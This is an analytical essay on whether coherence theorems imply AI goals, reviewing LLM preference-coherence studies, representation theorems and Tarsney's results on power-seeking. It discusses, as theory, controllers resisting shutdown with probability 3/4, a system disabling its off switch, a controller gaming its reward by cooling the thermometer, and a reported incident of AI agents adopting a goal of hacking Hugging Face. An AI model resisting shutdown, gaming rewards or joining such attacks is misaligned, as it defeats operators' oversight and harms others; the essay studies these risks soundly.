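Money-pump arguments assume that the agent's preferences stay fixed during the trades, and Gustafsson explicitly sets aside agents that revise them. They also assume that the trader knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. Both conditions are hard to meet with a system that is still learning how its surroundings work.

Suppose the controller believes that its fan cools the hall, and pays a small fee to switch it on. It then learns that an air vent does the cooling, and pays another fee to switch the fan off. The controller has now paid two fees and the fan is back in its original state, as it would be after a money pump. But it paid the first fee because it expected the fan to cool the hall, and the second to save electricity. Coherence arguments define a loss by the agent's own preferences, and the controller preferred the fan on before it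 learned about the vent and off afterward.

If the controller had considered both causal models from the start, we could judge both payments by its original ranking of policies. But we can't rely on that ranking after a surprise that fits none of its models, or after it acquires a new variable. If we use its new preferences instead, we judge the earlier trades with knowledge that it didn't have when it made them. Avoiding exploitation could at most make the controller's preferences coherent before the change and, separately, after it, without linking the two sets.

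Counting resources does not avoid this problem, because an agent can end up with less after responding sensibly to new information. In another of Arbital's examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange, makes three trades, and ends up with five apples and an orange. She would have done better not to trade, however she values the two fruits. But if she learned after the first trade that her oranges were about to rot, swapping them for apples was sensible. Similarly, the controller has lost both fees whatever it now believes. Competition may well eliminate systems that waste too much money, but it would favour systems that learn quickly over ones whose preferences never change. A controller that kept its original preference about the fan would save the second fee but pay for useless electricity every day.

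## Whether the choices of current AI systems fit the axioms

Researchers can also record what existing systems choose to test the first premise of the argument about AI, that capable agents obey the axioms. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a language model divide budgets and found its choices more consistent with utility maximization than people's. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Raman and colleagues introduced a benchmark in 2024 that gave models "report cards" on many elements of rationality. Most later tests ask a model to choose between two described outcomes.

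### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

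The answers vary, so the researchers fitted a model that allows for noise. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a fresh draw, on every occasion, from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The language model should choose x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time. If it chose x over z only half the time, no means or variances would fit all three figures.

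The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Larger models also assigned lotteries values closer to the expected utility of their outcomes.

A test of transitivity has to specify how much noise it allows. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for a model's judgments about seven moral principles. The weaker standard requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time for every pair, and the stronger one requires at least 90%. A model that chose x over y, y over z, and x over z 60% of the time each would pass the weaker standard and fail the stronger one.

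### What a good fit leaves open

A utility function for 500 outcomes requires only a complete, transitive ranking. Savage's postulates concern acts, which assign a consequence to every state, and a choice between a parrot and a fall in poverty involves no such acts. A good fit therefore doesn't test the sure-thing principle or whether utilities stay the same from one state to another. The lottery results bear more directly on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but they show that the average error shrinks with scale, not that preferences satisfy independence.

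The prompts are closer to Jeffrey's theory, since the model has to choose which of two propositions it would prefer to be true. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is roughly the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their probabilities. This is Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a disjunction, so the result supports his theory. But it doesn't test the impartiality axiom, and the 500 sentences don't form the atomless algebra that the theory assumes.

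Completeness is the hardest axiom to test this way, because a forced choice always produces an answer. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models chose between investment portfolios. Its completeness index is the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model with a preferential gap could score perfectly on that index by picking arbitrarily. If it always answered "A", averaging over both orders of the options would make it look indifferent between every pair of outcomes.

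Letting models decline to choose helps only sometimes. In *Mind the Gap*, many models gave neutral answers about their own values. But in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models had to work out what follows from someone's partial preferences. They almost never recognized when two bundles were incomparable, but they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer.

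### Small improvements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) present the main challenge to *Utility Engineering*. They took outcomes from its list and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A ladder about an endangered species might run from a slightly slower decline to a full recovery. They kept 100 ladders that passed their checks and had models compare every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a higher step at least as often as a lower one against the same statement.

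On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves never fell. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The table shows the share of curves that never fell for four of the models.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

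This measure is strict in that a single small dip makes a whole curve fail, even though the closest non-falling curve usually fits the data well (average R² of 0.93). But a model whose choices did not change along the ladder would pass, because a flat curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also unusually flat curves, so its lead may partly reflect insensitivity to the steps.

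Ajayi and colleagues interpret the dips as intransitivity, meaning that the model prefers A to B and A+ to A, yet prefers B to A+. But a model with a preferential gap between B and both versions of A could give the same answers. The weakest categories were religion and personal freedom, where one would expect values to conflict. This is consistent with a preferential gap, though the forced choices can't confirm it.

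### Order and wording

Some models respond more to an option's position than to its content. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker position bias, and GPT-4o had little or none. Buchanan and Foster found nearly perfect transitivity in their twelve models, but moving a portfolio within the menu could change the value a model assigned to it, and adding a third, plainly worse portfolio could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These effects change the choice only when the options are close.

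Wording has larger effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a premium product and a cheaper one. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate of premium choices by 248%. That may be reasonable, since a treat is a different occasion. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised the rate by 36%, though the payment method seems less relevant to which product is better.

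Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. However, some of their tasks specify a goal, and following a stated goal shows that a model can calculate but not that it has coherent preferences of its own. One reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, also strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to one with unknown odds. This violates Savage's postulates only if the model would still avoid the unknown bet after the experimenter swapped that bet's winning and losing outcomes. Otherwise, the model may simply think the unknown bet has less than a 50% chance of winning.

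### Whether the fit rises with capability

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start the tasks they chose, so that the choice had a consequence. When the tasks were Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). But when experimenters randomize the order of the options, a model that always picks the first one chooses between tasks at random, and so produces many cycles. Without the six most position-biased models, the correlation for Quora questions was −0.60. For a set of professional tasks, excluding models in a similar way left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

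Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but the cause matters for predicting more capable systems. If a trend comes mainly from models losing a habit of answering "A", it may stop once the habit is gone.

Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent at every size, but the standard model was less consistent than Mini both with and without reasoning. *Mind the Gap* found that the apparent improvement with capability depends on which questions allow neutral answers. It measured how well the ranking of values that a model states matches the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers about their values but not in the dilemmas, the match improved with capability (a rank correlation of 0.58). When both parts allowed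 neutral answers, or neither did, there was no clear trend.

### Prices, budgets and bets

Andrews proposes using representation theorems as tests. Savage's axioms cover every conceivable comparison, but economists have proved similar theorems for finite records of choices. If a record passes such a test, no further test of the same record can show that the choices are irrational by that standard. Andrews also suggests using the size of each violation as a training penalty, which requires no human labels.

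The first test checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent. Suppose a model gives "hot" weather a probability of 0.35 and "not hot" a probability of 0.75. Someone could sell it two tickets at those prices, each paying $1 if its outcome occurs. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, whatever the weather. The penalty is this guaranteed profit divided by the total stakes, or $0.10 / $2 = 0.05. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that the penalty is zero if and only if some probability measure fits the model's answers.

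The second test uses the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). When an agent buys bundle x although it could have afforded bundle y, it reveals that it likes x at least as much as y. If a chain of such choices leads from x to y, GARP requires that x was not cheaper than y when the agent bought y.

| Day | Price of a fan-hour | Price of a block of ice | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
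|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 fan-hours, 2 blocks | $10 | $9 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 3 fan-hours, 3 blocks | $9 | $8 |

On each day, the model could have bought the other day's bundle and kept a dollar. If more cooling is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious this conflict is by how far the budgets must shrink before it disappears. With just under 90% of its budget, the model could not have afforded the day 2 bundle on day 1, so the index is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1.

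Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits them. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average in the 2023 experiments, but those experiments used only two goods and relatively few budgets. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also uses this kind of design, in which the model divides 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. A model would get a perfect score by putting every point into the first account every time.

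The third test checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can explain a model's bets. Suppose a hot ticket pays $1 if the weather is hot, and a mild ticket pays $1 if it is mild. When hot tickets cost $2 and mild ones $1, the model buys four hot and two mild. When the prices are reversed, it buys one hot and two mild on a smaller budget. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost $8 the second time and the model spent only $5. But if each extra dollar is worth no more than the last, the first purchase requires the probability of hot weather to be at least twice that of mild, and the second requires it to be at most half. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015 which records of such purchases fit subjective expected utility. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

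Training with these penalties would not determine the model's goals, since a model with terrible goals can have a penalty of zero. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, because a forecaster and a shopper needn't agree. Andrews also recommends counting contradictions between paraphrases as violations. The budget penalty would conflict with Thornley's plan to train agents to have preferential gaps. An agent that favours fans by one standard and ice by another could reasonably make both purchases in the table, and the penalty would push it towards a single standard.

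There is some evidence that fine-tuning can give a model specific preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. This does not show whether such training would carry over from choosing portfolios to other tasks.

### From choices to work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

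Work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had room to improve. They also responded to some consequences, since work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. An expected utility maximizer might still ignore a sponsor's promise if it doubted that the sponsor was real, so the result doesn't prove that the models' preferences are incoherent. But it shows that a utility function that fits questionnaire answers very well can fail to predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

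*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which agents were asked to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed. Agents made more attempts for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In this experiment another attempt might directly bring about the outcome, whereas a better essay would help only by winning a competition.

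The results also depend on how researchers estimate preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty described later actions much better than stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighted a partner's payoff and the environment more heavily in questionnaires than in strategic games. But actions can also mislead. In small text-based worlds, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that information about the situation and the value of actions was often more reliable inside the model than in its behaviour.

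These tasks are short. The bitcoin experiment stopped after 300 turns, and Wang and colleagues cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens. Neither experiment shows whether an agent's preferences stay the same over a project lasting days.

### What would count against the first premise

The premise concerns systems more capable than these, so preference cycles in a small model's answers don't refute it. A very capable agent would be a counterexample if it did well at long tasks but kept violating the same axiom, even when the options were reversed or the question was paraphrased. The violation would also have to involve something the agent cares about, since ranking imaginary outcomes inconsistently does it no harm.

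A very capable agent that had preferential gaps and followed Thornley's rule for avoiding the money pump would also be a counterexample. To find one, researchers would have to offer capable agents real trades while they work, perhaps in computing time.

If developers adopt Andrews's penalties, later models may pass all three tests because of that training. Their success wouldn't show that capability or the threat of exploitation alone leads to coherence.

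## From a utility representation to claims about AI goals

The fourth premise of the argument about AI was that an agent with an expected-utility representation has goals of the kind that matter for AI risk. If a very capable system satisfies every axiom, the implications for its goals depend mostly on what its utility function is about.

### A robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Ngo (2019) largely accepts this objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose that at each of ten moments it can twitch left, twitch right or hold still, and that its program makes it twitch left and right in turn. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which the robot makes all ten programmed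 moves, and 0 to the other 59,048, then the robot maximizes utility, and no money pump can leave it worse off by this standard.

The same construction works for any policy. Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends it to every object in the universe by assigning utility 1 to the actual consequences of the object's behaviour and 0 to any others. This doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If an agent knows exactly what each action leads to, the axioms about gambles don't constrain its choices, and the only remaining requirement is a complete and transitive ranking of histories. Only one history happens, so some such ranking always puts it at the top.

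Ngo applies this to the traveller in Omohundro's example, who keeps paying for trips between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. If the traveller assigns utilities to whole histories, they may simply prefer histories in which they travel in a circle.

### Restricting what utility can depend on

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that they never meant utilities of this kind. Suppose that utility depends only on the state of the world at each moment. Let u(s) be the value of being in state s, and V(s) the total value the agent can expect from s onward. The agent always picks an action that achieves the maximum in

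V(s) = u(s) + maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Suppose also that the traveller values money, that its taste in cities doesn't depend on how much money it has, and that it can stay where it is. Then no choice of u makes the endless circle optimal, because the traveller would do better to stop in its favourite city and save the fares.

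The theorems don't justify restricting utilities to states instead of histories, since their axioms apply to whatever outcomes the theorist chooses. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires this restriction. The justification has to come from knowledge of the particular system. If developers graded the system on results, for example, a policy of going round in circles would have scored badly, and training would probably have removed it.

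The restriction also excludes some reasonable goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to determine whether the author has succeeded. Shah describes a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Similarly, an operator who forbids the controller to silence the alarm cares about both the final temperature and how the controller keeps the hall cool.

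Even when utilities are defined over states, an observer may be unable to find any incoherence. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey, so they aren't in the same state as before. People usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call the choices inconsistent, even though accepting the first time wouldn't have left them with a memory of refusing. But no axiom prevents an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

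Ngo concludes that behaviour is coherent only relative to the features of the world that people find important, and prefers to predict AI behaviour with an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. A later note on the post withdraws confidence in its two definitions of coherence but keeps the broad conclusion. That conclusion may make goal-directedness sound more subjective than it is. An engineer chooses to sort outcomes by temperature, but can then test whether sorting them that way predicts what the controller does next.

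### Whether the representation describes real beliefs

Even if everyone agrees that the controller's utility concerns temperature, the representation may not describe what the controller believes. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000, online in 2022), points out that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability.

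Suppose the controller's beliefs are on a scale from 1 to 10, with b(A) = 9P(A) + 1. Cold, mild and hot weather, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, get 5.5, 3.7 and 2.8. These numbers don't add up as probabilities do, because "mild or hot" gets 5.5, while 3.7 + 2.8 = 6.5. Suppose the controller also follows a different rule, and maximizes the sum of (b − 1) times utility over the three kinds of weather.

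| Action | Expected utility | Sum of (b − 1) × utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wiring alone | 0.95 | 8.55 |
| Keep the fan off | 0.725 | 6.525 |

Each total on the right is nine times the expected utility, so the controller makes the same choices. Savage's uniqueness result doesn't rule out this description, because that result covers only probabilities combined with the expected-utility rule.

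In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott asks when two representations make different psychological claims and when they express the same claim in two notations. One could dismiss b as a mere change of units, but that is harder to do with Meacham and Weisberg's example, f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2. This function turns a probability of 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 8, 0.99 into 98 and certainty into infinity. It still ranks propositions in the same order as p, so both imply the same preference about which of two events to bet on.

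Zynda's solution treats only the order as real. Meacham and Weisberg object that this loses too much, since we could no longer say that an agent finds one thing *much* more likely than another, or that one agent is more confident than another. They think these differences help explain behaviour, such as why people hesitate over some bets and not others. The differences also matter for software, since an engineer may want to know whether the controller rates the hall as almost certainly safe or only as more likely safe than not.

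### The case against resting decision theory on the theorems

Meacham and Weisberg's broader argument is a dilemma about treating the probabilities and utilities that fit an agent's preferences as the agent's beliefs and desires.

If the step is an empirical claim, it lacks support. People regularly violate the axioms, and we have no evidence about the psychology of a creature that always obeyed them. Beliefs and desires also interact with many things besides preference. For example, someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

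If the step is instead a definition, it can't be wrong, but it is uninformative. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. A utility function can fit both choices if it includes, for example, a love of bargains. But if utility includes every habit and impulse, it is only the part of preference that belief doesn't account for. Under this definition, a language model that always picks the first option on a list assigns higher utility to whichever option is listed first.

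The fourth premise faces the same dilemma. If an AI system's "goal" just means the utility function in its representation, every system that satisfies the axioms has a goal, and so does the twitching robot. But a goal in this sense needn't give a system any reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. If "goal" instead means something that would give it such a reason, the theorem doesn't show that the system has one.

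### The best overall interpretation

Interpretivists, such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, would reject the sharp contrast between fitting an agent's behaviour and describing its mind. On their view, to have a belief or goal is to behave in ways that the best overall interpretation explains by attributing it. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a goal because of its causal role. For example, beliefs change in response to evidence and combine with goals to produce actions.

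Both views give grounds to reject the twitching robot's utility function. It is a poor interpretation because it only restates the robot's program at greater length, and nothing in the robot plays the role of a goal. An interpretivist can also doubt the story that Sherlock Holmes takes on all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires while keeping his own preferences. If everything Holmes does and says still makes sense coming from Holmes, it is unclear what would make the new beliefs his.

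These replies seem right that a goal need not be a number stored in the network. But on these views the representation theorems have a smaller role, because a record of preferences is only some of the evidence. The best overall interpretation must also take account of simplicity, what the system says, how it responds to surprises and, for a functionalist, how it works inside. Meacham and Weisberg make the related point that even philosophers who deny that beliefs are real entities need empirical grounds for attributing them.

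Arguments about AI risk may not depend on how this dispute is resolved. If a system would reliably disable its off switch, its operators have a problem whether or not it really wants to keep running. They still need to be able to predict that it would disable the switch.

### Predicting choices in new conditions

Fernandez argues that when it is a good idea to model something as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is using the model. The test is then whether the model is useful. The twitching robot's utility function fails this test because one has to know what the robot will do before writing the function down.

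Suppose an engineer watches the cooling controller through a spring with both cold and mild days. It signals "on" to the fan on mild days and "off" on cold ones. A contractor then reverses the switch, so that "on" stops the fan and "off" starts it, and the controller gets enough data to learn this. Three explanations fit the spring record equally well.

| Account of the controller | Signal on mild days in spring | Signal on mild days after the change |
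|---|---|---|
| It follows a fixed habit | on | on |
| It prefers a normal hall to a warm one | on | off |
| It assigns utility 1 to whatever history occurs | on | no forecast |

If the controller changes its signal, this is evidence that it is goal-directed in Grace's sense of consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely. If it doesn't, it may be following a habit, or it may not have understood the change. The engineer needs separate evidence about the controller's beliefs to tell which.

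A utility function of the right kind can still fail to predict choices that involve outcomes missing from the data. The engineer knows from the spring record that a normal hall is worth 1 to the controller and a warm one 0.75. But the hall never overheated in spring, so an overheated hall could be worth 0 or 0.7. In a heatwave, the controller can accept a warm hall or try an emergency pump, which has a 50% chance of making the hall normal and otherwise lets it overheat. Trying the pump is worth 0.5 if overheating is worth 0, and 0.85 if overheating is worth 0.7. The controller would accept the warm hall in the first case and try the pump in the second, and the engineer can't tell from the spring record which it will do.

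To forecast choices in new conditions, an observer needs the agent's utilities to stay the same and to cover the new outcomes. The observer must also know what the agent now believes about its options. Finally, the agent must still divide up outcomes as the observer assumed, which it may not do if it has acquired new concepts. Obeying the axioms at one moment does not guarantee any of this. Accuracy on more questions of the same kind does not guarantee it either, as Zhou and Ackerman found when they moved from questionnaires to written work.

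### Power without known goals

We might be able to forecast a system's behavior without knowing its goals in detail if the same means serve nearly all goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines this idea for an agent that faces a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that every capable agent would have to do so to avoid exploitation. He also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change and that it breaks ties at random.

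Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The probability distribution has to meet three conditions:

- Symmetry: exchanging utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- Regularity: no range of utility functions, however small, has probability zero.
- Non-uniformity: the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally.

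An agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. Tarsney defines four ways position X can give an agent more power than position Y, and proves how likely a random agent is to choose X.

| X gives more power than Y if | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | above 1/2 |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | 1 |
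| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others, after one exchanges some outcomes for others | at least 1/2 |
| X extends Y's range in every direction after such an exchange | above 1/2 |

For example, suppose the hall will certainly be warm if the controller accepts shutdown, but the controller can choose between a warm hall and a normal one if it stays on. Suppose also that no controller is indifferent between the two halls. Half of all random controllers prefer a normal hall, so they stay on. The other half prefer a warm hall, which they can have either way, so they choose between staying on and shutting down with equal probability. A random controller therefore stays on with probability 3/4. But if staying on reduced a controller's utility even slightly, all those that prefer a warm hall would accept shutdown, and the probability would fall to about 1/2.

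Tarsney applies similar reasoning to free information, which never removes an option, and more tentatively to money, energy and computing power. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that the thesis becomes uninteresting if "power" means an ability to achieve one's ends that comes with no downside. Tarsney replies that his results also cover power that does have downsides. If one position extends another's range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the wider one.

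The results are weaker for choices that open some possibilities and close others, as most real choices do. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, for every pair, which position a random agent is more likely to choose. In a version of his proof with four outcomes, position X lets the controller rule out one condition of the hall and makes the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it raise the probability of one condition to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

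| Controller's utilities | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| One condition is worth 0 and three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One condition is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We need to know something about an agent's goals to say which position of power it will seek. An agent that finds only one outcome bad wants the power to prevent it, while an agent that finds only one outcome good wants the power to promote it. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is the exception, because no expected utility maximizer would rank it below any other position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks his results are more informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems that have to compete with many others.

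The results also depend on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, as they were for the twitching robot, the controller can't both resist shutdown and comply in the same history, so neither choice offers all the lotteries of the other. Suppose that one history can follow compliance and three can follow resistance. If there are no ties, a random controller still resists with probability 3/4, because its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four. But this figure depends on assuming that a history of seizing the controls is as likely to be its favourite as a history of compliance. Developers try to make that assumption false, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems are even approximately random.

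### The argument from training

A different argument for AI goals uses no representation theorem. Developers want systems that can finish long tasks, so they reward results, such as a program passing its tests. Fixed habits often fail when conditions vary, so training favours policies that notice obstacles and find another way to reach the result. A system that does this reliably is goal-directed, even if it violates the theorems' axioms. Tarsney similarly expects people to build increasingly agentic systems because such systems can replace human labour, and notes that a language model can already plan and carry out an objective that a user types in.

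Current agents offer some support for modeling AI as pursuing goals. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which one AI agent supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and hundreds of others adopted it. Knowing the goal makes it easier to predict what such agents will try next, even if nobody has checked whether their preferences are complete or satisfy independence.

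This argument also gives a reason to restrict utility to outcomes, which the theorems do not. But it depends on what developers reward, and they can reward how a task is done as well as its result. Training may also leave the goal uncertain. If developers reward the controller when a thermometer reads "normal", it may come to pursue a cool hall, a low reading or its operators' approval. All three goals earn the same reward until the controller finds a way to cool the thermometer without cooling the hall.

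Staying switched on would help with any of these goals, so predicting power-seeking doesn't require knowing which one the controller has. It does require the goal to extend far enough in time and scope. More money or computing power would be of little use to a controller whose goal covers only the next hour and what it can do with its own fan, but much more useful if the goal covered the hall's temperature for years to come. Training on longer and more open-ended tasks seems more likely to produce these broader, longer-term goals, but that is a claim about how training generalizes, and researchers have to test it by experiment.

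The argument from training also doesn't require complete preferences. A controller that doesn't rank some vent settings against each other would still prefer a stronger fan if the fan improved results on every standard the controller uses.
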